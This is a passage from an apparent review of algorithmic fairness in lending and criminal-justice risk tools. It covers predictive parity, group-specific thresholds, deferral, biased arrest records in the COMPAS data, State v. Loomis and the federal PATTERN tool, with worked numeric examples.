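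Gaebler and Goel offer a simpler repair. Their test finds discrimination against a group only if its members get fewer approvals and those who are approved repay more often. They prove that this conclusion is correct if the groups' true risks have a monotone likelihood ratio. Suppose both conditions hold for a group:

- If the group has the lower base rate, then under an equal or more lenient threshold its borrowers would repay no more often than the other group's. They repay more often, so its threshold must be higher.
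- If the group has the higher base rate, then under an equal or more lenient threshold it would get at least as many approvals as the other group. It gets fewer, so its threshold must again be higher.

In the lending example, A's borrowers repay more often, but A also gets more approvals, so this test correctly finds no discrimination.

The assumption of a monotone likelihood ratio held approximately in Gaebler and Goel's data on loans, the bar exam, COMPAS and police stops. They could only estimate the risks from the information available to them, and their loan data covered only applicants who had received loans. Discrimination can make the assumption fail. A lender that ignores useful information about one group, as lenders did when they refused loans to whole neighborhoods, makes that group's good and bad risks harder to tell apart.

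Error rates also depend on people far from the threshold. Camp imagines a county whose police start arresting many more Black residents for minor offenses. These new defendants have low scores, so they lower the FPR for Black defendants, although nothing has improved for anyone else. In the lending example, if 200 more people with a score of 0.2 joined group A, its FPR would fall from 30 to 12 percent. Its PPV would stay at 70 percent because PPV depends only on people above the threshold.

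### A separate threshold for each group

Raising the threshold on a calibrated score either raises the PPV or leaves it unchanged. A lender can therefore adjust each group's threshold until the PPVs match. Canetti and colleagues show that this works for any target PPV between the highest group base rate and the top score, provided the same scores occur in every group. When many people share the threshold score, the lender may have to choose among them by lottery.

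Suppose the lender gains one unit from each repaid loan and loses one unit from each default, so a loan is worth making if the chance of repayment is above 50 percent. The next table compares four rules for the 400 applicants.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | PPV in A | PPV in B | TPR in A | TPR in B | Lender's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.6 | 100 | 50 | 70% | 64% | 70% | 42% | 54 |
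| Stricter for B | 100 | 20 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 18% | 48 |
| More lenient for A | 125 | 50 | 64% | 64% | 80% | 42% | 49 |
| One threshold of 0.8 | 50 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 40% | 11% | 36 |

To raise B's PPV to 70 percent, the lender approves the 10 people with a score of 0.8 but only 10 of the 40 with a score of 0.6. Of the 30 it turns away at 0.6, 18 would have repaid their loans. The lender would now pass Becker's test, even though it approves everyone in A with that score.

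The lender can instead lower A's PPV to 64 percent by approving half of the people in A with a score of 0.4. This costs the lender 5 units and leads to 15 more defaults in A, which may also harm those borrowers, without benefiting B. The cheaper option for the lender depends on the sizes of the groups. If B had half as many applicants, being stricter with B would cost 3 units instead of 6.

Under both options, the group with the lower base rate must meet a stricter standard. Canetti and colleagues consider this clearly unfair when that group is already disadvantaged. Using the same threshold for every group therefore conflicts with making positive predictions equally reliable, and a lender that chooses equal reliability may also face legal limits on setting thresholds by race or sex.

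In criminal justice, the same adjustment hurts the group with the higher base rate. That group usually has the higher PPV at a single threshold, so equalizing the PPVs means lowering its threshold or raising the other group's. When Canetti and colleagues adjusted the COMPAS thresholds to equalize predictive values, the new thresholds were much stricter for Black defendants than for white ones.

The size of the adjustment depends on how the court weighs the two errors. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) trained their own model on ProPublica's data and compared white defendants with all others. When they gave wrongly detaining a person ten times as much weight as wrongly releasing one, the best single threshold was a risk of 85 percent, which already produced a PPV of 92 percent in both groups.

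In another case they reversed the weights, and the best single threshold fell to 15 percent. At that threshold, the PPV was 42 percent for white defendants and 50 percent for other defendants. The best way to equalize the PPV was to detain white defendants with a risk above 27 percent and other defendants with a risk above 5 percent, which meant detaining almost everyone who was not white. Under the single threshold, 11 percent of the people released in each group were rearrested. Under the separate thresholds, the rate was 18 percent for white defendants and 3 percent for other defendants.

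The same model satisfied predictive parity at one threshold and failed it at another. As Baumann and colleagues conclude, passing the test does not show that a model is fair in general, because the result depends on the threshold and the distribution of scores.

### When the best rule refuses the best applicants

In the lending example, the lender approved people in order of their scores within each group. Baumann and colleagues show that this is not always the most profitable way to satisfy predictive parity.

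Suppose the PPV has to be 60 percent in every group. The lender then earns the same average amount per loan from any set of borrowers with that PPV. If that amount is positive, the lender wants to approve as many people as possible while keeping their average chance of repayment at 60 percent.

If a group's base rate is below 60 percent, approving everyone would make the average too low. The lender can correct this with the fewest refusals by turning down the people with the lowest scores. If the base rate is above 60 percent, the average would be too high, and the lender would instead turn down those with the highest scores.

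For example, if a lender gains 7 units from each repaid loan and loses 3 from each default, any loan with more than a 30 percent chance of repayment is worth making.

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 with a score of 0.4, 500 with a score of 0.6 | 5 with a score of 0.5, 5 with a score of 0.9 |
| PPV if the lender approves everyone | 50% | 70% |
| Lender's gain if it approves everyone | 2,000 | 40 |

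To raise the PPV in the large group to 60 percent, the lender would have to refuse 500 profitable applicants and lose 500 units. It would lose only 30 units by lowering the PPV in the small group to 50 percent, which means refusing the five people with a score of 0.9. The lender would then be refusing the five people most likely to repay while lending to five members of their group who are less likely to repay.

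A regulator could require lenders to approve people in order of score within each group. In this example, that rule would make predictive parity impossible, because the small group's PPV would be at least 70 percent and the large group's can't exceed 60 percent.

Baumann and colleagues got a similar result in a simulation with a continuous range of scores and the same gains and losses. The larger group had 20,000 people and a base rate of 39 percent, and the smaller had 2,000 people and a base rate of 60 percent. The best rule refused everyone in the smaller group whose chance of repayment was above 84 percent. When the two groups were the same size, the best rule used an ordinary threshold for each group, but the values were strange. It required a 44 percent chance of repayment in the group with the lower base rate and only an 8 percent chance in the other.

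*Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) gives a condition under which the best rule under predictive parity always selects the highest scores in each group. The condition uses each group's PPV under the single threshold that would be best without a fairness requirement. It holds if the lowest of these PPVs is at least as high as the highest base rate. The first lending example meets the condition, since the lower PPV is 64 percent and the higher base rate is 50 percent. The example with the small group fails it, since the lower PPV is 50 percent and the higher base rate is 70 percent.

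The condition always holds when no group's base rate is above the threshold, because the PPV of a calibrated score cannot be below the threshold. Selective employers and cautious lenders use high thresholds, so they are likely to meet it. Zeng and colleagues prove that if the condition fails and the better-qualified group is small enough, no rule that selects the highest scores in each group is optimal, apart from some technical exceptions. This is most likely to happen when the threshold is low and a small group is highly qualified.

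They also built an algorithm that estimates each person's chance of the outcome and checks whether the condition holds. It warns the user if the condition fails, and otherwise searches for the group thresholds that equalize the PPVs with the least loss of accuracy. In a simulation with base rates of 20 and 60 percent, the algorithm cut the average PPV gap on new data from 11.3 to 3.8 percentage points, while accuracy fell only from 78.1 to 77.8 percent.

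A small drop in accuracy can come with a large loss for some people. In the first lending example, a stricter cutoff for group B lowers the share of correct predictions in that group from 69 to 66 percent, but it cuts the share of creditworthy people in B who get a loan from 42 to 18 percent. Accuracy barely changes because avoided defaults offset most of the lost good loans.

If the NPVs must be equal too, separate thresholds are usually not enough. Baumann and colleagues prove that in every group but one, the best rule must then reject some people who score higher than others it accepts. Suppose the lender in the first example keeps the threshold of 0.6 for B, which gives a PPV of 64 percent and an NPV of 71 percent. To match both figures in A, it must approve about 119 people whose scores average 0.64. The top 119 scores in A average 0.65, slightly too high, so the lender would have to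 refuse about seven people who score 0.6 and approve seven who score 0.4 instead.

### Deferring some decisions

Canetti and colleagues suggest leaving some cases to another decision-maker, such as a loan officer or a parole board, and requiring equality only among the cases the tool decides. In one version, each group has two thresholds. The tool makes a positive prediction above the upper threshold and a negative prediction below the lower one, and defers everyone in between. They prove that if the same scores occur in both groups, some choice of thresholds equalizes both the PPV and the NPV across the groups.

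In the first lending example, the tool could approve people with a score of 0.8, refuse those with a score of 0.2 and defer the rest. The positive and negative predictive values would both be 80 percent in each group. The tool would defer half of A and 55 percent of B. Error rates among the decided cases would still differ, with an FNR of 20 percent in A and 67 percent in B.

Another version defers people until those who remain have the same mix of scores in each group, which equalizes the PPV, NPV, FPR and FNR among the decided cases. In the lending example, this means deferring 50 people from each group.

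| Score | Deferred in A | Deferred in B | Decided in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 30 | 50 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the decided cases in both groups have a PPV of 64 percent, an NPV of 70 percent, an FPR of 20 percent and an FNR of 48 percent. The base rate among these cases is now 41 percent in both groups, so the equal rates are consistent with Chouldechova's result.

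The difference in base rates has moved to the deferred cases. Of the 50 people deferred in each group, 76 percent would repay in A and 28 percent in B. That gap is 48 points, up from 12 in the original base rates, so the second decision-maker faces a much more severe form of the same conflict. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that the whole process cannot equalize all four measures. They think it might still count as fair if the second decision-maker never makes mistakes, but loan officers and judges will sometimes be wrong.

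In the COMPAS data, making the PPVs and NPVs approximately equal required deferring fewer than 20 percent of defendants. Equalizing all four measures required deferring about 36 percent of all defendants when only Black defendants were deferred. When only white defendants were deferred, it required deferring about 25 percent of all defendants, or about two thirds of the white defendants. Deferring the same share of each group also required deferring about 25 percent.

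The method that equalizes all four measures mostly deferred people with very high or very low scores. The tool is most informative about these people, so deferring them loses much of its value. The two-threshold method deferred people with intermediate scores, for whom a second opinion is more useful, but its thresholds were harsher for Black defendants.

Canetti and colleagues note that a defendant whose decision is deferred may stay in jail until another hearing, and that a delayed loan may be hardest on poorer applicants, even those very likely to repay. The institution also pays for the extra reviews, although it may be able to afford more careful ones if the tool handles most cases cheaply. If one group is deferred more often than another, equal error rates among the cases the tool decides do not reflect the burden of waiting.

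### Better information about one group

The remedies so far leave the score unchanged. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Lazar Reich, 2021) proposes gathering more information about the group with the lower base rate, a strategy called "affirmative information". The goal is to raise that group's TPR, so that its creditworthy members have a better chance of getting a loan.

The argument starts from the fact that uncertain predictions stay close to the group average. Lazar Reich models each applicant's ability to repay as a number and assumes that the data explain a share γ of the variation in it. For a person with ability a in a group with average ability μ, the expected score is:

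expected score = (1 − γ)·μ + γ·a

Suppose two groups' average ability differs by 20 points. If a lender's financial data explain half of the variation in ability, two equally able people from different groups will have expected scores 10 points apart. If the data explain 80 percent, the difference is 4 points. These differences are the same even if the lender never sees which group a person belongs to, as long as the financial data account for the difference between the groups.

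Lazar Reich found this pattern in American survey data. The model used people's assets, debts and income, but not their education, to predict whether they would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. People with at most a high school degree still had a lower true positive rate and a lower false positive rate than people with more education. Removing more data would not have solved the problem, and might have made it worse by increasing uncertainty.

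Lazar Reich proves that when base rates differ and predictions are uncertain, the group with the lower base rate can match or exceed the other group's TPR only if its share of the approvals is greater than its share of the creditworthy applicants, its predictions are more reliable, or both. More reliable here means a higher NPV and a PPV at least as high as the other group's.

A lender can raise B's share of approvals by lowering the threshold for B, as in traditional affirmative action. In the first lending example, approving 53 of the 70 people in B with a score of 0.4 would make the TPR 70 percent in both groups, but B's PPV would fall from 64 to 52 percent. Equalizing the PPVs would instead require a stricter threshold for B.

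Better information can narrow both gaps at once. Suppose the lender obtains rent payment records for group B. Among the people in B with a score of 0.6, the new information moves 15 people up to 0.8 and 15 down to 0.4. Among those with a score of 0.4, it moves 15 up to 0.6 and 15 down to 0.2. If the new scores are still calibrated, a threshold of 0.6 gives these results for B.

| Measure for group B | Old scores | New scores |
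|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50 | 50 |
| Repaid loans | 32 | 35 |
| Defaults | 18 | 15 |
| PPV | 64% | 70% |
| TPR | 42% | 46% |
| Lender's gain | 14 | 20 |

The PPV now matches group A's with the same threshold for everyone. The lender makes as many loans as before and gains 6 units, which it can put toward the cost of the records. This fits Lazar Reich's argument that a lender can profit from better information and so has its own reason to approve more people from the group. But the TPR has risen only slightly and is still far below group A's 70 percent.

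Fifteen applicants who would have received loans no longer do, and on average six of them would have repaid. Everyone in B also gives up some privacy that people in A keep. The remedy depends on information that separates good risks from bad ones, which a lender may not be able to get for people with short or irregular financial histories.

More information does not always bring the PPVs closer together. If the lender could replace every score of 0.4 or 0.6 in B with a score of 0.2 or 0.8, B's PPV would rise to 80 percent, and loans to B would be safer than loans to A. Equally good information about A would raise A's PPV to 80 percent as well. Both groups would then have an NPV of 80 percent. The lender's total gain would rise from 54 to 96 units, before the cost of the information. But the TPR would be 80 percent in A and 63 percent in B, because the base rates would still differ.

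## What if the base rates are recorded wrongly or respond to the predictions?

An auditor checks predictive parity by comparing a tool's predictions with recorded outcomes, but the records may contain the wrong mix of people or miss many of the events they are meant to count. The tool may also change how people and institutions act, so that the base rate partly depends on the tool. Most of the examples here come from criminal justice, where a positive prediction means a predicted rearrest.

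### The extra recidivists in ProPublica's file

ProPublica wanted to know which defendants had a new arrest within two years of their COMPAS assessment, but its records ended in March 2016, so they didn't cover two full years for anyone assessed after April 1, 2014. ProPublica dropped the people assessed after that date who had no new arrest but kept the 998 who already had one. Barenstein discovered the mistake by plotting the number of defendants by assessment date.

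Removing these 998 people lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. Barenstein also estimated the rate at 34 percent from a larger file of 10,331 defendants that does not have this problem, so 36.2 percent is about right.

| Measure | Black, ProPublica's file | Black, corrected | White, ProPublica's file | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
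| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| NPV | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| FPR | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

For all defendants together, the PPV falls from 61 to 52 percent and the NPV rises from 69 to 76 percent.

The FPR stays the same because it covers only people without a new arrest, and the mistake added none of those. The FNR covers only people with a new arrest, and it barely changes because the extra recidivists had similar scores to the rest. Of the extra recidivists, 62 percent had a medium or high score, compared with 63 percent of those who belonged in the file.

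Like a higher base rate, the extra recidivists raise the PPV and lower the NPV. The mistake multiplied both the number of recidivists and the odds that a positive prediction was correct by 1.44, raising the odds from 1.10 to 1.59. The factor was 1.41 for Black defendants and 1.50 for white defendants, which made the two PPVs look closer than they were. If it had been the same for both races, the mistake could not have created or hidden a violation of predictive parity. The corrected gap is six percentage points instead of four, and is unlikely to be due to chance.

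Correcting ProPublica's mistake therefore leaves its finding about error rates intact but weakens Northpointe's claim of predictive parity. Both Northpointe and Flores et al. had reanalyzed the data without noticing the mistake.

In ProPublica's file, COMPAS met Meehl and Rosen's standard for both groups. In the corrected file, it no longer meets the standard for white defendants, because it is right for 69 percent of them and predicting no new arrest for all of them would be right for 70 percent. It still meets the standard for Black defendants, for whom it is right 62 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for predicting no new arrest.

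### When arrests miss offenses

The corrected file gives a better count of arrests, but a court usually wants to know who will commit a crime. Suppose a tool flags 100 people, 60 of them go on to offend, and police arrest 60 percent of those 60. The records then show only 36 correct predictions. In general, suppose records capture a share d of the people who offend, whatever the tool predicted for them, and police arrest nobody wrongly. Then:

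recorded PPV = true PPV × d

The same recorded PPV can therefore correspond to very different true PPVs. For example, a recorded PPV of 36 percent means a true PPV of 60 percent where d is 0.6, and 90 percent where d is 0.4.

Suppose a tool flags 400 of 1,000 people in each of two groups. In both groups, police later arrest 144 of the people it flagged and 72 of the other 600. The recorded figures are identical, so the tool appears to satisfy every criterion that compares groups.

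| Measure | Recorded in both groups | True values where d = 0.6 | True values where d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 22% | 36% | 54% |
| PPV | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| NPV | 88% | 80% | 70% |
| TPR | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| FPR | 33% | 25% | 9% |

The recorded TPR is correct because arrested offenders are a random sample of all offenders. The recorded FPR is too high because it counts flagged offenders who escape arrest as false positives. In the group whose offenses police detect more often, 40 percent of flagged people do not offend, compared with 10 percent in the other group. An auditor with only the arrest records would not see this difference.

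The auditor could also make the opposite mistake. If the true PPV were 60 percent in both groups, the recorded PPVs would be 36 and 24 percent, and the auditor would report a violation of predictive parity that did not exist. Equal recorded PPVs imply equal true PPVs only if d is the same in both groups.

### How many missing offenses would change the COMPAS results?

Recording may also depend on the prediction. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, allow for this by calculating a range for each true rate. They call people who reoffend without an arrest "hidden recidivists". The true PPV is lowest if all the hidden recidivists had low scores and highest if they all had high scores. For simplicity, they treat the records of Black defendants as complete and consider hidden recidivists only among white defendants.

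They then consider what would follow for COMPAS if both groups' true reoffending rates were equal. In ProPublica's uncorrected file, this requires that 12 percent of all white defendants reoffended without being recorded as doing so. The table below gives the ranges from their formulas. Its last column shows the result if whether a reoffense was recorded did not depend on the score.

| Measure | Black defendants | White, recorded | White, possible range | White, recording independent of score |
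|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 59–94% | 77% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% | 5–29% | 16% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% | 37–60% | 48% |

Even at the ends of the ranges closest to the figures for Black defendants, the gaps are 16 points in the FPR and 9 points in the FNR, and these two smallest gaps cannot occur together. The gaps in COMPAS's error rates would therefore remain in this scenario even though the true base rates were equal, whereas many people explain them by the difference in base rates. In most of the scenarios that Fogliato and colleagues consider, COMPAS's disparities would be larger than the recorded ones.

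Missing offenses could also undermine the evidence that COMPAS is calibrated. If 4 percent of white defendants were hidden recidivists, meaning their new offenses went unrecorded, COMPAS could fail a standard regression test of calibration. At 7 percent, it might fail however their scores were distributed. In another test, 20 hidden recidivists would be enough for it to fail if all of them had a score of 8. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme patterns are unlikely. In a more realistic example, a tool they built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The whole discrepancy could be due to about 7 percent of white recidivists escaping arrest, and lowering white offenders' scores would then be a mistake.

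### Which arrests are a good measure of offending?

The evidence that police detect offenses unequally is strongest for drug crimes. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although the arrest rate for drug offenses is more than twice as high for Black people. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites figures in which Black people make up 12.5 percent of illegal drug users and 29 percent of drug arrests. At those rates, the number of drug arrests per user is almost three times as high for Black people as for everyone else. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) used a national survey of self-reported offenses. Among those who admitted to drug offenses or to driving under the influence, Black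 and Hispanic men had higher arrest rates than white men.

Researchers have often treated arrests for violent crime as a less biased measure, partly because police have less discretion over them. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this on about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one offender and one victim, that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016.

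| Offense | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For robbery and assault, the difference is the reverse of that for drug crimes, and much of it comes from geography. In Memphis, 89 percent of recorded simple-assault offenders were Black, and 26 percent of these assaults led to an arrest. In Nashville, 57 percent of offenders were Black, and 54 percent of the assaults led to an arrest. Within each city, the arrest rates were similar for Black and white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, and that people who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

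Differences in arrest rates between cities can distort a tool's apparent reliability even when race plays no part. Suppose 60 percent of the people a tool flagged in Memphis, and 60 percent of those it flagged in Nashville, went on to commit one simple assault that police knew about. At the two cities' arrest rates, the PPV calculated from arrests would be 16 percent in Memphis and 32 percent in Nashville.

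The study provides less evidence about crimes that victims never report, and victims reported only about two in five violent victimizations in 2019. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of the offender's race was mostly small, and its direction depended on which incidents they included. They also mention a study of crimes that Black and white offenders committed together, in which the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. The evidence therefore doesn't support a single correction for race that a court could apply to arrests for violence.

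These arrest rates are also not values of d, because they are per offense and d is per person. Someone who commits more crimes has more chances to be caught. At arrest rates of 57 and 43 percent per offense, the chance of at least one arrest differs by 14 points for someone who commits one assault, but by only about 5 points for someone who commits five, if the chances are independent. People with high scores probably offend more often, so d is likely higher among offenders the tool flags than among other offenders.

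Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that arrests also exaggerate Black people's involvement in violent crime, but parts of their evidence are weak. They write that Black people have a higher arrest rate than white people for violent crime but a lower conviction rate. However, their conviction figures, 39 percent Black and 58 percent white, are shares of all convictions, and the Black conviction rate per person would be higher than the white rate. They also rely on the success rates of police stops, which are subject to the problem of infra-marginality.

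They also argue that biased arrest data undermine the claim that fairness makes predictions less accurate. When they required a model of the corrected COMPAS data to satisfy statistical parity, the number of Black defendants it wrongly predicted would not be rearrested rose from 107 to 250. They consider this increase a poor measure of the harm to society because an arrest does not show that someone is dangerous. But undetected offenses by white people do not make these 250 predictions correct. The mistakes would be harmless only if the arrests were wrongful or were for conduct that the court did not need to prevent, such as minor drug possession.

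Unequal detection affects the scores as well as the outcomes, since most risk tools count past arrests. Zilka and colleagues calculated scores on four such tools for 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Among people of the same age and sex with similar arrest records, Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than white people, on a scale where each tool's full range is 100 points. The researchers then used national surveys to estimate how many offenses had not led to arrest, and added simulated offenses to people's records to account for them. When they compared people with similar numbers of offenses, including the simulated ones, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 points.

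The simulation relies on national arrest rates, which may not hold in Harris County, and on a guess about who committed the undetected offenses. The Black–white gap persisted when the researchers varied their assumptions, but the results for Hispanic people were unstable. The study therefore gives good reason to think that an audit based on arrests can miss bias in the scores, but the size of that bias is uncertain.

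The same problems affect research that uses COMPAS data to test new fairness methods. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarizes the objections of Bao and colleagues (2021) that no reliable record of actual offending exists to correct the arrest data, and that the information used to predict arrest is racially biased. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in this field, warns that a tool's true fairness may differ significantly from what biased data show. A method that equalizes the PPV in such data makes predictions of arrest equally reliable across groups, but it may make the reliability of predictions of crime less equal.

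### When people respond to the tool

A tool can also change the outcomes people use to judge it. If police watch flagged people more closely, they will detect more of those people's offenses. With a true PPV of 60 percent, raising d from 0.6 to 0.8 among flagged people would raise the recorded PPV from 36 to 48 percent, even if nobody behaved differently. Behavior may change too. Barenstein mentions research in which judges used COMPAS scores to guide bail decisions, and longer time on bail affected whether defendants reoffended.

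In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) ask whether an institution could use people's responses to make base rates equal. In their model, the outcome is compliance with a rule, such as paying tax, and a positive prediction brings a favorable decision, such as no audit.

Each person first decides whether to comply, at a private cost c. The institution then sees a noisy signal of that choice and makes its decision. A favorable decision is worth r more to the person than an unfavorable one, and Penn and Patty call r the stakes. People who comply receive a favorable decision with a probability equal to the TPR, and people who do not comply receive one with a probability equal to the FPR. Complying is therefore worthwhile if:

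c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

The base rate is the share of the group whose costs are low enough to meet this condition. An institution can raise the base rate by making its decisions more accurate or raising the stakes.

In Penn and Patty's method, the institution first adds randomness to its decisions so that the TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. It then sets the stakes separately for each group so that the same share of each complies. This makes the base rates equal, so the PPVs are equal too and the conflict that Chouldechova identified no longer arises.

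In one of their examples, compliance costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the average cost is 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. A person with a negative cost prefers to comply even without an incentive. The next table adds a TPR of 70 percent and an FPR of 20 percent in both groups.

| Stakes for X | Stakes for Y | Base rate in X | Base rate in Y | PPV in X | PPV in Y |
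|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 16% | 78% | 40% |
| 2 | 2 | 84% | 50% | 95% | 78% |
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 78% | 78% |
| 2 | 4 | 84% | 84% | 95% | 95% |

With equal stakes, fewer people in Y comply, so the PPV is lower there. Stakes of 2 for X and 4 for Y equalize every rate in the two-by-two table, but the same decision then has different consequences in each group. In both groups, 30 percent of people who comply receive an unfavorable decision by mistake, and that mistake harms a member of Y twice as much as a member of X.

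The institution can raise the stakes for Y through larger rewards or harsher penalties, and each gives a different group grounds to object. With larger rewards, members of X can complain that they receive less for the same decision. Harsher penalties fall on Y, the group that already finds it harder to comply. Penn and Patty note that governments already do something similar when they tie fines to income and benefits to need. They present their method as proof that all these rates can be equalized, and do not recommend unequal stakes in general.

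Equal compliance requires unequal stakes when one group has higher compliance costs throughout the distribution, as Y does here. Otherwise, equal stakes can sometimes produce it. For example, if X's costs had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and Y's costs and the error rates stayed the same, stakes of 4 for everyone would lead 84 percent of each group to comply. The incentive would exceed the costs of most members of Y, while some members of X would still have costs above it.

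Equal stakes can also equalize the base rates by discouraging the behavior the institution wants. If Y's average cost is −1 instead of 1, the only equal stakes that equalize the base rates are −4, which means that the institution makes the supposedly favorable decision worse for people than the unfavorable one. Compliance then falls to 16 percent in both groups, from 50 percent in X and 84 percent in Y without any incentive.

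The method works only if people change their actual behavior. If they only learn to look compliant, the base rates still differ and the conflict remains. Penn and Patty also assume that people know how the institution will treat them before they act, which fits taxes and benefits better than medical diagnoses or past crimes. In their model, people choose their behavior before the institution classifies them, whereas a parole tool predicts behavior that has not happened yet. To set the right stakes, an institution would also need to know how the burden of complying varies within each group, although it cannot observe any individual's burden.

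## How have other criminal justice tools and decisions been judged by their predictive values?

COMPAS was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants in Broward County, but not for women and men. ProPublica estimated that 61.2 percent of men rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of women. Researchers have made similar comparisons for two tools that the US federal government uses, and economists have done so for police searches. A positive prediction from one of the tools is that a person will be rearrested, while in a search it is an officer's judgement that a driver is carrying contraband.

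### Women and men with the same score

The method behind these two figures counts each person only for as long as the records cover them, so the follow-up mistake that Barenstein found should not affect the figures. A judge who knew only the overall rate for high-risk defendants would be misled mainly about women. If women made up 15 percent of the high-risk group, the overall rate would be 59 percent, 12 points above the rate for women and 2 points below the rate for men.

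ProPublica found that women were 19 percent more likely than men to get a medium or high COMPAS recidivism score, after adjusting for age, race, criminal history, type of charge and later arrest. In the same regression, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to get such a score, but their higher base rate could help explain that. Women have a lower base rate than men, so base rates cannot easily explain their higher scores. On the separate COMPAS score for violence, women's odds of a medium or high score were about half those of men.

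If a court wants a high score to be equally reliable for both sexes, it has to take sex into account. It can use a higher cutoff for women or a tool that gives them fewer points for the same record. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

The politics of using sex in risk scores differ from those of using race. A larger share of Black than white defendants had a new arrest at each COMPAS risk level, so using race to make the levels equally reliable would have raised Black defendants' scores. Using sex lowers women's scores, so men are the ones with reason to object.

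### *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis's sentencing judge had seen his COMPAS scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which California Courts (2024) republishes, Loomis argued that any use of gender in the scores violated his right to due process. The state replied that men and women have different rates of recidivism, so a gender-neutral tool would be inaccurate for both.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed with the state. It reasoned that a tool that does not account for gender "will misclassify both genders", and that using gender to improve accuracy benefits defendants as well as institutions. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on gender. The judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

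The Wisconsin court did not decide whether accuracy would justify sex-specific risk scores against an equal protection claim, because Loomis had not brought one. He had cited a 1976 equal protection case in which the US Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's different drinking ages for men and women, even though the state had statistics to support them. The Wisconsin court also barred judges from using risk scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be.

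The accuracy argument also depends on how COMPAS used gender. The two sides disputed this because Northpointe kept its method secret. According to the state, Wisconsin gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with a reference group of their own sex. That method would not make high scores equally reliable for women and men. If a high score means the top 30 percent of one's own sex, the tool marks equal shares of women and men as high risk, although fewer women reoffend.

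Suppose the highest-scoring 30 percent of each sex includes 45 percent of those of that sex who will be rearrested. With base rates of 47 percent for men and 31 percent for women, as in the federal data below, a high score would be right for 70 percent of the men who received one and 47 percent of the women. Comparing women only with women can therefore make their high scores less reliable than men's. The court also noted that nobody had completed a study of COMPAS's accuracy in Wisconsin, so it had no local evidence that using gender helped.

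### Separate tools in federal prisons

The federal prison system scores men and women with different tools. The First Step Act of 2018 required it to assess prisoners' risk, which led to PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days of approved programs, or 15 days if they stay at minimum or low risk. A medium or high rating therefore reduces a prisoner's credit by up to 5 days each month.

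On the tools for general recidivism, a 28-year-old man with six criminal history points, a high school diploma and zero points on every other item scores 42. A woman of the same age and record scores 34. The medium level starts at 40 for men and 39 for women, so he is rated medium risk and she is rated low risk. Their scores differ mostly because he gets more points for his age and loses fewer for his diploma.

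The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested PATTERN on 35,136 men and 5,157 women released between October 2018 and September 2019. It is the latest PATTERN revalidation listed in the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA*. The researchers calculated the scores after these people were released, because prisons did not start using PATTERN until January 2020. General recidivism meant any rearrest, except for minor traffic offenses, or any return to federal custody within three years. In the next table, a medium or high rating counts as a positive prediction.

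| Measure | Men, general | Women, general | Men, violent | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47% | 31% | 19% | 6% |
| PPV | 68% | 61% | 32% | 18% |
| NPV | 73% | 75% | 92% | 95% |
| FPR | 29% | 11% | 38% | 7% |
| FNR | 30% | 64% | 22% | 76% |

The general tools have fairly similar predictive values for men and women, but their error rates differ, as they must when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Among people who do not reoffend, men are nearly three times as likely as women to be rated medium or high risk. Among people who do reoffend, women are about twice as likely as men to be rated minimum or low risk.

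Scoring men and women separately still leaves a PPV gap of seven percentage points. The Bureau could close it by counting only a high rating as positive for women, which would raise their PPV to 70 percent. But their false negative rate would rise from 64 to 86 percent.

### Race and the federal tools

Federal probation officers use another tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), to help decide how closely to supervise people. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, and Recidivism*, tested it on 34,794 federal offenders. ProPublica called this the largest study of racial bias in American risk tools since 2013.

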